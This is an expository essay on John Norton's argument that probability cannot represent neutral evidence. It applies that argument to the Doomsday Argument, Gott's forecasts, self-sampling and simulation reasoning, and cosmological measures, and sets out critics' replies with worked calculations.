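# John Norton's "Cosmic Confusions" objection to doomsday and typicality reasoning

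## Neutral evidence, contrary evidence, and why Norton says probability cannot separate them

Inductive inference is reasoning from evidence to conclusions that the evidence does not guarantee. Bayesians hold that it should follow the rules of probability: a hypothesis has a probability, and new evidence raises or lowers it. John D. Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, accepts that this works in many fields, but argues in *Cosmic Confusions* (2010) that it fails when the evidence has no bearing on a hypothesis either way. A Bayesian who tries to express that neutrality spreads probability over many possibilities, so each gets the very low value it would deserve if the evidence counted against it. Evidence that merely fails to support a hypothesis is then mistaken for evidence that the hypothesis is false. Cosmologists often have little evidence on very large questions,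 and Norton traces several striking conclusions to this confusion, including the Doomsday Argument, according to which our place in time makes an early end of humanity more probable.

The dispute needs a little vocabulary. Write P(H|E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, and B for the background, meaning whatever we know before E comes in. The prior is the probability of H on the background alone. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and the posterior is the probability of H once the evidence is in. Bayes' theorem connects them. Its ratio form, for two theories T1 and T2, is

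P(T1|E&B) / P(T2|E&B) = [P(E|T1&B) / P(E|T2&B)] × [P(T1|B) / P(T2|B)].

If T1 and T2 are equally probable before the evidence, and the evidence is three times as probable under T1 as under T2, T1 ends up three times as probable as T2. If both theories entail the evidence, both likelihoods are 1, so the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

Norton objects mainly to a different rule, additivity. Under this rule, if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Exactly one of H and not-H is true, so P(H|E) + P(not-H|E) = 1.

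### Two multiverses

Norton distinguishes neutral from contrary evidence with two imaginary multiverses (collections of many universes). In the first, the other universes obey the same fundamental laws as ours, but constants such as Planck's constant h, which sets the scale of quantum effects, have other values there, and nobody has any indication of what those values are. A physicist could still know a good deal about these universes, for example, that electromagnetic radiation travels in waves through nearly all of them. In the second multiverse, new universes arise by a chance process whose law spreads probability broadly over the possible values of h.

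Suppose the question is whether h lies in some narrow interval. In the second multiverse, a probability of, say, 0.001 is correct because it follows from the law of the chance process. It is also correct to assign probability 0.999 to h lying outside the interval, and reasonable to expect that. In the first multiverse, anyone who assigns 0.001 to the interval must also, by additivity, assign 0.999 to everything outside it. They are then nearly certain of something about h on no evidence, even though the 0.001 can look like a modest way of admitting ignorance.

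A probability of 1/2, rather than a low number, could mark neutrality between a claim and its negation, but three exclusive possibilities cannot each have probability 1/2, and a question about the value of a constant has far more than three answers. Norton finds 1/2 too definite even with two outcomes. Norton (2007), in *Probability Disassembled*, compares two atoms. One is an atom of radium 221, to which he gives a half-life of 30 seconds, so it has a probability of 0.5 of decaying in the next 30 seconds. The other is an atom of whatever radioactive element comes first in the first nuclear chemistry textbook of the year 2100. Assigning 0.5 to the second atom as well would mean expecting decay about half the time in situations of this kind, and nothing supports that expectation.

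In the same paper, he traces additivity to a choice about what the bottom of the scale means. If support runs from complete belief down to complete disbelief, any support A loses must go to its negation, and an addition rule follows. If the scale instead ran down to complete ignorance, A and its negation could both be at the bottom. Probabilities use the first scale, so a value near zero means disbelief, even if the person who assigned it did not intend that.

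Critics who want to keep probability have conceded much of this. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) imagines someone who knows only roughly how long Shakespeare's *The Tempest* is. If this person considers 20,000 word counts equally plausible, they give a probability of 1/20,000 to the claim that the play has exactly 16,633 words. They would also give a tiny probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film. Only the second claim would be surprising if true, but the two small probabilities don't reflect this difference. Benétreau-Dupin defends a Bayesianism of imprecise credences, which uses sets of probability functions instead of a single one, but grants that Norton is right about anyone who represents ignorance with one uniform distribution.

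### Completely neutral support

Norton's own proposal covers only the extreme case, in which the background leaves a whole field of possibilities open and favors none of them. He writes [A|B] for the support that B gives to A, with square brackets as a reminder that the values need not be probabilities. Norton defines completely neutral support by three clauses:

- [T|B] = 1 for every proposition T that B entails;
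- [F|B] = 0 for every proposition F that contradicts B;
- [A|B] = I for every other proposition A.

The letter I stands for "indifference" or "ignorance". It is a single fixed value, and it is not additive. If A and C both have the value I, then so does "A or C", provided that B does not settle whether "A or C" is true. Norton uses 1 and 0 for continuity with probability, not for their arithmetic. This is a fragment of a theory. Norton thinks disfavoring and neutrality lie in different directions, so no single line from 0 to 1 could represent both, and he says he knows of no adequate account of the larger space.

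Bayesians have a notion of irrelevant evidence, which Norton does not dispute. E is neutral toward A in this sense if learning E leaves the probability of A unchanged. A lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning still has that chance after its owner hears that it is raining. The news of rain is neutral, but the total evidence weighs heavily against the ticket winning. Norton's [A|B] measures the support from the total evidence, not the change made by a new piece of evidence. He claims that the prior P(A|B), from which every such change starts, can never itself be neutral.

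Norton also means support in an objective sense, as the degree to which one proposition bears out another, regardless of what anyone thinks. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, which contains the formal derivation, Norton (2008) still wrote of ignorance and degrees of belief, wording he regretted two years later. The distinction matters because subjective Bayesians, who take probabilities to be personal degrees of belief, can reply that a prior is only an opinion and that evidence will remove its influence in the long run.

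Norton replies with the example of a cosmic parameter that can take any of infinitely many values k1, k2, k3, and so on. The priors must eventually shrink toward zero, or their sum would exceed 1. Suppose someone arbitrarily assigns 0.00095 to k135 and 0.00005 to k136, and the evidence then rules out every other value. Both hypotheses entail that evidence, so their ratio stays at 19 to 1, and that person is now 95% sure of k135. All of that confidence comes from the arbitrary prior. One more observation might correct it, but scientists have to draw conclusions before the long run is over.

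### The derivation from indifference

Norton gives two arguments that every open proposition should get the same value. One starts from the principle of indifference, which is that outcomes we have no grounds to distinguish should get equal support. The principle has a bad reputation because it leads to contradictions. Norton regards it as close to a truism and blames the contradictions on the further assumption that support must be probability.

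Norton's best case is a slightly altered version of a puzzle by the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of water to wine lies between 0.5 and 2. We can divide this range into three parts: 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. Nothing favors any part, so each gets probability 1/3, and the ratio lies between 1 and 2 with probability 2/3. The ratio of wine to water also lies between 0.5 and 2, so by the same reasoning it has probability 1/3 of lying in each of the same three parts. But a wine-to-water ratio between 0.5 and 1 is the same as a water-to-wine ratio between 1 and 2, so the same fact about the glass gets both probability 1/3 and probability 2/3.

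Von Mises let the ratio run from 1 to 2. With Norton's range, the two descriptions are symmetrical, because swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one into the other. No feature of one description makes it the right place to apply indifference, since the other has that feature too.

A probabilist can still handle this particular wine-and-water example by using a probability density proportional to 1/x, which Norton himself derives. This density gives probability 1/2 to "more wine than water" and 1/2 to the opposite. It is not uniform over either ratio, so the three equal parts no longer get equal probabilities, but it is consistent and keeps the same form when wine and water are swapped. Norton replies that deeper ignorance brings more symmetries than any density can satisfy.

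Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. Our knowledge stays the same if we redescribe x as 1 − x, so x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. Norton holds that our knowledge also stays the same if we redescribe x as 1 − √(2x − x²), which, like the first redescription, maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself and returns the original value when applied twice. This second redescription turns the values below 0.5 into the values above roughly 0.134, so those two ranges must be equally probable. Then "above 0.5" and "above 0.134" have the same probability, and the stretch between 0.134 and 0.5 has zero probability. Repeating the argument at other points gives the whole range zero probability, although its total probability should be 1. No one would use the second redescription in practice, and a critic may refuse to treat it as equal to the first. Norton treats them as equal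 because we know nothing about x that would count against the second.

Without additivity the contradiction disappears. Norton returns to the glass in *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of his later book *The Material Theory of Induction*. He assigns the value I to each of two outcomes, more wine than water and more water than wine. He then splits the second into a water-to-wine ratio between 1 and 1.5 and one between 1.5 and 2. We know as little about the resulting three outcomes as we did about the two, so all three get equal support. That support is still I, because "more wine than water" is on both lists. A part therefore has the same support as the whole that contains it, and this also holds if we split the other side instead. Norton applies the argument to h as well. By passing from h to h², he finds equal support for "h lies between 1 and 2" and "h lies between 1 and 4".

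### The derivation from negation

The other argument doesn't use partitions. If we know nothing about A, we have no more reason to accept A than its negation, so [A|B] = [not-A|B]. Norton imagines someone waiting for a coded message about "land" and "sea" who finds that the message will use a different codebook. Each number in it stands for the negation of what it stood for before, so the number that meant "sea" now means "not sea". If the person has no idea what message will come, the support for its content stays the same.

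To this he adds monotonicity, the condition that a proposition never has more support than something it entails. "h is at most 1" entails "h is at most 2", and "h is above 2" entails "h is above 1". Leaving out the background B for brevity, we get

[h ≤ 1] ≤ [h ≤ 2] = [h > 2] ≤ [h > 1] = [h ≤ 1].

The chain begins and ends with the same degree, so all four degrees are equal. The same argument applies to other intervals, so every proposition that the background leaves open again has the same value, I.

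Monotonicity is open to slight doubt. Norton himself had pointed out that, on hearing that a coin did not land heads, we would sooner settle on "tails" than on "tails or on its edge", even though the first entails the second. But that example concerns which hypothesis to adopt, and it is hard to see how a weaker claim could have less support than a stronger one. The argument depends mostly on the condition on negation. Benétreau-Dupin finds this condition plausible for someone who wants a single representation of ignorance, but also very strong, and sees no compelling reason to impose it on every rival account.

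### Objections to the derivation

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, tried to save it by restricting where it applies. In his example, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and the principle gives a probability of 1/3 that he comes from France. Combining Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles raises that probability to 1/2. If the principle applies only to the finest list of possibilities, the probability stays at 1/3 and Norton's first derivation cannot begin.

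*Why Not Bayes* gives two replies. The first is that there may be no finest list of possibilities, because the values of a continuous quantity divide into intervals, and every interval divides again. The second is that there may be a finest list that we cannot identify. The first reply is strong for constants of nature. Only the second is available for a man from one of three known countries, and it amounts to supposing that we know less than we do. Norton is open about this. Whenever a critic finds an asymmetry among the possibilities, Norton supposes that we know even less, until the symmetry returns.

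Norton answers a similar complaint about negation the same way. "France" covers one country and "not France" covers two, so the claim and its negation seem unequal. But in the glass of wine and water, "more wine than water" covers one part of the range on one description and two parts on the other, and we cannot tell which count matters. The derivation therefore shows only that if the evidence is too thin to favor any way of dividing up the possibilities, support is completely neutral. Norton still has to show case by case that the evidence is that thin.

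Benjamin Eva, in *Principles of Indifference* (2019), agrees that no partition deserves special treatment but rejects Norton's result. A factory makes cubes with sides of at most 2 feet. On Norton's assignment, "a face has an area between 1 and 2 square feet" and "a face has an area between 1 and 4 square feet" have equal support. If equal support means equal confidence, someone given a gamble that pays a million dollars in the first case would not pay a cent to exchange it for one that pays the same in the second. Eva calls this deeply irrational. Norton could answer that neutral support is no guide to betting, and he says elsewhere that people whose evidence is neutral should decline certain bets.

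But Eva's diagnosis does not depend on bets. Two outcomes that we have no grounds to rank may be incomparable rather than equal. Someone who declines to rank the areas 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 against one another can still rank "1 to 4" above "1 to 2". Norton's own papers somewhat strengthen this objection. His 2008 framework includes the assumption that any two degrees of support are comparable, and a year earlier he had listed that assumption among the most vulnerable in his system.

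If the invariances together contradict probability, perhaps nobody is ever in a state where all of them hold. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading objective Bayesian, came close to this view. Norton quotes his 1973 remark that the wine-and-water problem leaves so much unspecified that no solution can satisfy every symmetry. In his last book, Jaynes dismissed "complete initial ignorance" as too vague for mathematics. Norton calls that circular, because Jaynes's only reason for finding the problem badly posed is that his methods cannot solve it.

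It is harder to say what facts could make the invariances hold. *Why Not Bayes* concedes that devices such as coins and dice could not, because their outcomes have chances, and chances are additive. Norton points instead to indeterministic physical systems whose laws allow several outcomes but assign no probability to any of them. For these systems, he renames his three values "necessary", "possible" and "impossible".

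The reply shows that the assignment is coherent, since if rain is possible and snow is possible, then rain or snow is possible in exactly the same sense. It also shows that physical facts, not only ignorance, can warrant such an assignment. It helps less with cosmology, because Norton's first multiverse contains no law of this kind. By stipulation, we have no idea where its values of h come from, so the case for I there rests on ignorance alone. A Bayesian can agree that every interval of h is possible and still want to know how well supported each one is.

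## The Doomsday Argument with and without probabilities

In the Doomsday Argument, we have slightly more evidence than we had for the constant h. We know either how many people have lived so far or how long humanity has lasted, and the argument bases a forecast on that one number.

### The argument by birth rank

The best-known form, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, counts people. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, works through it with two hypotheses: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose we begin by thinking these equally probable. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so each of us has a birth rank (a place in the order of births) near 100 billion. If we reason as though we were a random draw from all the humans who ever live, which is the self-sampling assumption,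 then any particular rank has probability 1/N when the total is N. Our rank is 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total as on the larger, and with equal priors Bayes' theorem gives

P(200 billion | our rank) = 1000/1001 ≈ 0.999.

Olum puts the number of people so far at 60 billion, but any rank below both totals gives the same answer. The argument doesn't need equal priors either. Someone who starts out giving the smaller total a probability of only 1% ends up giving it about 91%, and it takes a prior of around one in a thousand to leave the two totals about equally likely.

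An example with an urn makes the reasoning look compelling. In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) describes an urn that holds either 10 numbered balls or a million, with equal probability. A blindfolded person draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of that draw is one in ten if the urn holds 10 balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so the urn holds 10 balls with a probability of about 0.99999. Gerig then multiplies the numbers by ten billion, replaces balls with births, and gets the same near-certainty that the total number of human births is the smaller one, though he later rejects the argument in this simple form.

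### The argument by duration

Norton analyzes a version that uses time instead of births. A process lasts T years in all, and we find that it has already lasted t years. If we are equally likely to find ourselves at any point in it, the likelihood is p(t|T) = 1/T for every T greater than t. (The small p marks a density, here a probability per year.) For two possible durations, with T1 shorter than T2,

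p(T1|t) / p(T2|t) = (T2/T1) × p(T1)/p(T2).

The evidence increases support for a shorter total duration T1, relative to a longer one T2, by a factor of T2/T1. For example, support for a total of one million years increases tenfold relative to support for a total of ten million.

Norton thinks this is far too much to learn from so little, and he attributes the problem to the likelihood. It was meant to express only that, for a given T, no moment between 0 and T is preferable to any other. Using the same constant for every T would express this too, and the constant would cancel, leaving the ratio unchanged. But the total area under a probability density must be 1, so a flat density from 0 to T must have height 1/T, which is lower when T is larger. According to Norton, the whole shift toward an early end comes from this adjustment.

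With the urn, the lower likelihood has a physical basis. If someone repeatedly mixed the balls and drew one, number 7 would come up in about a tenth of the draws from the small urn and a millionth from the large one. Norton makes the same point about a deck of cards, where the ace of hearts has a probability of 1/52 only once someone shuffles and deals. But nobody drew us from the set of all past and future humans. *Against Self-Location* (2024) lists the Doomsday Argument among the arguments that depend on beliefs about our own location. On the claim that we live in a computer simulation, it argues that no physical process places a person in a real or simulated life, so a person can rationally be highly confident either way.

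Norton's diagnosis needs a qualification, though, because additivity fixes the height of a flat density but doesn't require the density to be flat. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) keeps ordinary probabilities and makes the birth rank k of a person, Alice, part of the description of who Alice is. The probability that Alice exists is then zero if fewer than k people ever live. Otherwise, it is the small probability that the person with rank k also has Alice's other properties, which is the same for a total of 200 billion people as for 200 trillion. Knowing k therefore rules out totals below k and has no other effect. The factor 1/N comes from additivity and the assumption that we could have had any of the N ranks, and a Bayesian can drop that assumption while keeping additivity.

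### Norton's rule for neutral evidence

Norton's own analysis starts from completely neutral support, in which every possible end time has the value I. Bayes' theorem is about probabilities, so he needs another rule for taking evidence into account. He keeps one consequence of the theorem and posits it separately:

Suppose the background B is completely neutral between T1 and T2, so that [T1|B] = [T2|B] = I. If T1 and T2 both entail the evidence E, then [T1|E&B] = [T2|E&B].

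In the earlier example, where a cosmic parameter must be either k135 or k136, this rule supports both values equally, whereas the arbitrary prior led to a probability of 95% for one of them. Norton calls the rule the simplest choice but not the only one, and he has described logics in which it fails.

He first applies it to a weakened form of the doomsday evidence, namely that T is greater than t. Every end time after t entails this, so all of them still have equal support.

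A Bayesian can agree, because if we learn only that humanity has outlasted t, the likelihood is 1 for every later end time, and the ratios between the probabilities of those end times don't change. The doomsday argument's shift toward earlier end times depends on the exact value of t, which this version of the analysis leaves out. Norton recognizes this and then restores the exact value.

### Which clock?

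To say that we are equally likely to find ourselves at any point in a process, we have to decide how to measure its length. Norton lists several possible measures, which he calls clocks: years, volumes of expanding space, people, people weighted by lifespan, and people together with other primates that have advanced cognitive abilities.

The result depends heavily on whether we measure humanity's span in years or in births. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that, with 95% probability, we live in the middle 95% of humanity's time span, so the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. He estimated our species' total lifetime at 0.2 million to 8 million years. If humanity is 200,000 years old, it has at most another 7.8 million years at this level of confidence. Gott also applied the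 reasoning to births. Olum reports that 70 billion past births then imply at most 2.7 trillion future ones, which would take about 19,000 years at the current birthrate, roughly 1/400 of the upper limit calculated from years.

Norton supposes that one clock is correct but that we have no idea which. He infers that we must treat all clocks alike, so the support for an end between two dates must not change when we relabel the dates. Write [T1, T2|t] for the support that t gives to an end between T1 and T2, both later than t, and take any other future interval from T3 to T4. We can always find an increasing function that leaves t where it is, takes T1 to T3 and takes T2 to T4. That function is a change of clock. Since the same rule for support applies on both clocks,

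[T1, T2|t] = [T3, T4|t] = I.

An end between 1,000 and 2,000 years from now thus has the same support as an end between one million and ten million years from now. Two intervals have the same support even if one is part of the other.

This result covers only finite intervals. By a similar argument, "humanity lasts beyond T1" has the same support, which Norton calls I*, for every T1 after t. He concedes that invariance is not enough to prove that I* equals I, though he finds it plausible that some further condition would be. Without one, we can't use his argument to compare the support for an end between 1,000 and 10,000 years from now with the support for survival past 10,000 years, which is closer to what people want to know.

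Being unsure which clock is right also probably doesn't require treating every clock alike. Norton's candidates are few, and each has some rationale, but his proof needs every increasing relabeling, including those with no purpose other than to stretch a thousand years over nine million. A Bayesian who is unsure whether to count years or births could divide their probability between those two clocks. On any clock, the likelihood is inversely proportional to the clock's reading at the end of the process, which is higher for later ends. The likelihood therefore favors earlier ends on every clock, and on any mixture of clocks.

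The size of the shift depends on the clock, and we can make it as small as we like by choosing a clock that advances little enough after the present. If we really had to admit all clocks, a Bayesian could say that the evidence favors an early end but could not say, even roughly, by how much. That is weaker than Norton's conclusion, but it would still remove the basis for the argument's alarming numbers.

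### The argument from units of time

Norton also argues that the Bayesian analysis breaks down on its own terms. By Bayes' theorem,

p(T|t) = (1/T) × p(T)/p(t) for T greater than t.

Norton points out that the doomsday problem, as posed, contains no information about time scales. An oak is different. We know that oaks live for some 400 to 500 years, so we should reason differently about an oak that is 100 days old and one that is 100 years old. With no such knowledge, the analysis should come out the same in days as in years. From this he infers that the ratio p(T)/p(t) cannot depend on T, which gives

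p(T|t) = C(t)/T,

where C(t) may depend on t but not on T. The area under this curve from t to infinity is infinite, so it cannot be a probability density. If we nevertheless read it as a measure of support, any finite interval gets a finite amount and everything after it gets an infinite amount. All the support then lies with arbitrarily late ends, the opposite of what the Doomsday Argument was supposed to establish.

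The inference is mistaken, and a short calculation is enough to check it. Changing the units multiplies both t and T by the same number A. The probability of any small interval must stay the same, so

T × p(T|t) = AT × p(AT|At).

Norton states this condition himself, in a footnote. It requires T × p(T|t) to keep its value whenever t and T grow in the same proportion, so that quantity can depend only on the ratio t/T. The general solution is

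p(T|t) = g(t/T)/T,

where g can be any non-negative function. Norton's formula satisfies the condition only if C is a constant, which is the special case in which g is constant too.

Now let g(t/T) be t/T. The density is then t/T², and the area under it from t to infinity is t × (1/t) = 1. If t = 100 years and T = 200 years, the density is 100/200², or 0.0025 per year. In days, it is 36,500/73,000², or about 0.00000685 per day, which is again 0.0025 per year. So this density is independent of units and is a valid probability density.

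It is also the posterior behind Gott's forecasts. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, derives it for birth ranks. Let r be our rank and N the total, with likelihood 1/N and prior k/N, where k is a constant. Adding up (1/N) × (k/N) over all totals from r upward gives p(r) = k/r. The posterior is therefore

p(N|r) = (1/N) × (k/N) / (k/r) = r/N².

If our birth rank is r, the probability that the total number of people who will ever live exceeds x is r/x, so we can be 95% confident that the total is at most 20 times our rank. For a rank of 100 billion, that is two trillion people.

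The derivation also shows where Norton goes wrong. With Gott's prior, the ratio p(T)/p(t) is t/T, which depends on T but has no units, so changing from years to days does not change it. Independence of units leads to a prior proportional to 1/T (the Jeffreys prior, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys) when T is the only quantity in the problem, but once we know t, it also provides a time scale.

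Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, is highly critical of Gott but arrives at the same posterior. He argues that Gott uses the wrong prior and leaves out a factor of T, which is needed because a process we find in progress is more likely to be a long one. If we include this factor and start from a prior proportional to 1/T², which contains no time scale, the posterior is again t/T².

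Norton could still object to the prior, since the areas under 1/T and 1/T² are also infinite. He says Bayesians tolerate an infinite total in a prior if the posterior has a total of 1, as it does here, but he takes the need for such priors as a sign that probability is the wrong tool. Olum gives a reason to share his unease. If the prior is cut off at a lifetime of 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years, as Gott suggested, the Berlin Wall, when new, would have had about one chance in a million of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

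In his 2021 book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton states the argument's conclusion more strikingly. He sets T1 = t and T2 = 10t, assumes equal priors, gets a ratio of 10, and concludes that doom now is "ten times more likely" than survival to 10t. But the ratio compares the probability density of ending at t with that of ending at 10t, whereas survival to 10t also includes every later end time. Gott's posterior gives a 10% chance of lasting beyond 10t. For a species 200,000 years old, it puts the chance of ending in the coming year at about one in 200,000, so survival to the age of two million years is some 20,000 times as probable as doom this year.

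Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, finds a similar problem with the argument by birth rank, which allows only two totals for the number of people who will ever live. He allows any total up to 10^100, with equal priors. Once we know our rank, a total of exactly 100 billion is 1,000 times as probable as a total of exactly 100 trillion. But it is only about as probable as the thousand totals just above 100 trillion combined, and there are vastly more large totals than small ones. With a rank near 100 billion, the posterior probability that the total exceeds 100 trillion is about 97%.

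With the same likelihood and the same rank, Gott's prior gives that claim a probability of 0.1%. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but Schwarz's is flat over totals while Gott's is flat over their logarithms. This disagreement supports Norton's complaint about neutral priors much better than the argument from units does.

### When the prior rests on evidence

Gott needs a prior that expresses ignorance because he wants to forecast from age alone. Leslie doesn't need one, since in his version we first estimate the danger from nuclear war, asteroids and other threats, and then raise the estimate because of our early birth rank.

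Rough estimates of this kind exist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) cites a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, as of March 2026, and an estimate of about one in six from the philosopher Toby Ord. If, for illustration, extinction by 2100 means the total of 200 billion and survival means 200 trillion, the factor of 1,000 raises 5% to about 98%, and one in six to 99.5%.

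Norton's rule doesn't apply to a Metaculus forecast, which may be poor but isn't completely neutral. Olum thinks a sensible estimate has two peaks, one for extinction fairly soon and one for spreading through the galaxy and surviving for a very long time. He adds that how long our species has existed is irrelevant to many of the dangers, since it hardly matters how long people took to develop the means of destroying themselves.

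In another of Olum's examples, the prior is not in doubt, because the outcome depends on fair dice and Norton accepts that dice have real chances. A gambler is about to throw the dice and will spend any winnings on something that increases the number of future people, such as space colonies. Doomsday reasoning implies that the gambler will probably lose, because a win would place everyone alive today among the very first humans. This conclusion seems absurd, and if it is, the fault must lie in the likelihood or in the choice of clock. If the colonies would multiply people without making humanity last longer, counting births makes a win improbable, while counting years leaves the odds unchanged.

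An example from outside the doomsday debate also counts against using 1/T in every case where we know an age. Suppose someone finds a radioactive nucleus in a laboratory and learns its age t. The decay law gives the prior for its total lifetime T. Olum points out that multiplying this prior by 1/T gives the wrong answer. The correct posterior is the decay law with lifetimes shorter than t removed. We are more likely to come across longer-lived nuclei because they exist for more of the time, and this contributes a factor of T that cancels the 1/T.

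Caves offered Gott a bet on the same principle. He compiled a list of 24 pet dogs and picked out the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gives each an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each dog, Caves offered to bet $1,000 that it wouldn't, at 2-to-1 odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, saying he didn't do bets, and objected that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list. Caves would have won all six bets. About half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular old dog an even chance of doubling its age.

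Facts can sometimes support Gott's rule. Olum found that the distribution of running times for Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 peaked at around 50 to 100 days, then fell off roughly as 1/T^1.7. That is close to the 1/T² prior in Caves's analysis, which helps explain why Gott's predictions for long-running shows did well. The record of other shows justifies the probabilities in the Broadway case, but we have no record of other humanities that could justify them in ours.

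Someone comes across a nucleus or a dog from outside the process, but we find ourselves inside humanity, so the extra factor of T doesn't carry over automatically. For birth ranks, it would have to come from the self-indication assumption, the disputed rule that one's existence favors hypotheses with more observers. Norton can object to Leslie's likelihood without that rule, because he denies that any process made our rank random. But he has no rule for combining real chances, such as those of the gambler's dice, with neutral evidence about our place in history. The natural answer is to keep the dice at their usual odds, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* provides a way to do this with ordinary probabilities.

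## Typical observers, multiverses and fine-tuning

The Doomsday Argument treats us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Other arguments use the same assumption, typicality, to work out what kind of civilization or universe we live in. Norton thinks several of these arguments share a mistake, which he calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, 999 in a large civilization and one in a small one, and you have no information about which of them you are. If each possibility has a probability of 1/1,000, additivity gives a probability of 0.999 that you belong to the large civilization. Belonging to it means being its first member, or its second, and so on up to the 999th. If support is completely neutral, each of these possibilities has the value I, and joining them with "or" leaves the value at I. "You belong to the small civilization" also has the value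 I. The fallacy is to express neutrality by giving each possibility a small probability, add up the probabilities, and read the total as strong support.

### Where Norton finds the fallacy

In 1996, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all. He argued that only one possible world contains no beings, while infinitely many contain some, and that each world is equally probable, so the probability of there being nothing is 0. Van Inwagen suspected that something was wrong with this argument and wanted to know what. Norton answers that we know almost nothing that bears on which world is actual, so the evidence is neutral about each world and therefore also about whether the actual world is one of those that contain something.

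In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum supposes that a civilization that fills its galaxy has a billion planets with ten billion people on each. Even if only 10% of existing civilizations are that large, just one person in about 100 million lives in a small civilization like ours. If we reason as though we were a random sample of observers, we should be nearly certain that we live in a large civilization, but we don't. Olum concludes that there is a serious error either in our picture of the universe and its civilizations or in anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from our being observers. Norton can accept this and place the error in anthropic reasoning, because if the evidence about who we are is neutral, it never supported a confident prediction that observation could contradict. *Too Early?*, a reply to Olum, keeps anthropic reasoning and argues instead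 that large civilizations become more common as the universe ages, so we may yet discover one or become one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true. Either civilizations like ours almost never reach a stage with enormous computing power, or those that do almost never run many simulations of their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that reach this stage, g the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

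fgN / (fgN + 1).

If f and g are both 1% and N is a billion, the formula gives about 0.99999. The conclusion is an "or", but this formula supports it, and Norton does not object to that. He objects to the next step, in which we become 99.999% confident that we live in a simulation because 99.999% of people like us do. Bostrom later separated this step from the three-way conclusion. If we reject the step, we can still conclude that one of the first two claims is true or that almost everyone like us lives in a simulation.

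Norton's last example is an argument that the cosmologist John Barrow offered at a 2009 conference as a test of how committed people are to anthropic reasoning. The argument is that infinite universes contain infinitely more observers than finite ones, so our space is almost certainly infinite. If universes of both kinds exist, the argument needs only the assumption that we are a random draw from their inhabitants. If there is just one universe and we don't know its size, the argument also needs the self-indication assumption.

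### Shuffling and dealing

Norton does not rule out probabilities for observers or universes, but he holds that a collection of them is not enough to justify assigning any. The physical facts must also include what he calls a randomizer, which does what shuffling and dealing do for a deck of cards.

He applies this condition to a measure that Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart proposed in 1987 for the set of possible universes. The equations of cosmology provide a natural way to compare volumes in a space whose points are whole universes. Physicists also use volumes of this kind for gases, where volume is connected with frequency because they expect a gas to pass through its possible states and spend roughly equal times in equal volumes. A universe does not pass through the other universes it could have been, so volume has no such link to frequency. Gibbons and his colleagues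 appealed instead to the principle of indifference, which Norton thinks justifies equal support but not probabilities.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) has no randomizer either. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002), its author, denies that a "cosmic fortune wheel" assigned souls to bodies. He calls the probabilities epistemic, meaning that they express how evidence bears on theories. If we know that an event has a physical chance of 30%, we should be 30% confident that it will happen. By analogy, if we know that 30% of the observers in our reference class are in some situation, we should start out 30% confident that we are in it. Norton replies that calling the probabilities epistemic doesn't explain why they should be probabilities.

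Norton's main evidence is the difficulty of choosing a reference class. If one civilization has 999 people and another has one, counting people gives a probability of 0.999 of being in the large civilization, while counting civilizations gives 1/2. We could also count minutes of experience. Norton compares this to Planck's constant, where we are indifferent over the values of both h and h², but no single probability distribution can represent both. Bostrom has tried to find the correct class by eliminating those with unacceptable consequences, but Norton thinks the evidence is too weak to single one out.

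Olum uses an example to argue for counting people. You receive an invitation to an experiment in which thousands of people will be in groups of 10 or 1,000, with equally many groups of each size. You should expect to be in a large group, with a probability of 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. This is convincing partly because we imagine an organizer who assigns people to groups at random. Such an organizer is a randomizer, so Norton can accept the 99% without accepting the same reasoning for civilizations.

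### Can science do without typicality?

Bostrom's papers are older than *Cosmic Confusions*, but they contain arguments that he could use against it. One is that science needs SSA. Bostrom points out that an evaporating black hole emits matter at random, so there is a tiny chance that it emits any given object, even a brain that seems to remember reading an instrument. If the universe is large enough, every possible human observation occurs somewhere. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, the observed value, and a rival puts it at 3.1. Both theories make it almost certain that someone observes 2.7, so that fact cannot favor either. Bostrom instead uses the stronger evidence that we observe 2.7. A far larger fraction of observers do so if the first theory is true, and SSA treats this fraction as the probability that we would.

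Norton answers in a footnote that no sampling is necessary. Under the poor theory, our own run of the experiment was very unlikely to give the result it did, and other people's experiments are irrelevant. This reply works well for an example of Olum's. When he wrote, physicists had searched without success for a Higgs particle with a mass of up to 115 GeV. Even if its mass were 75 GeV, some civilizations in an infinite universe would have missed it through bad luck. But physicists can calculate that our own accelerators would have had only a tiny chance of missing it.

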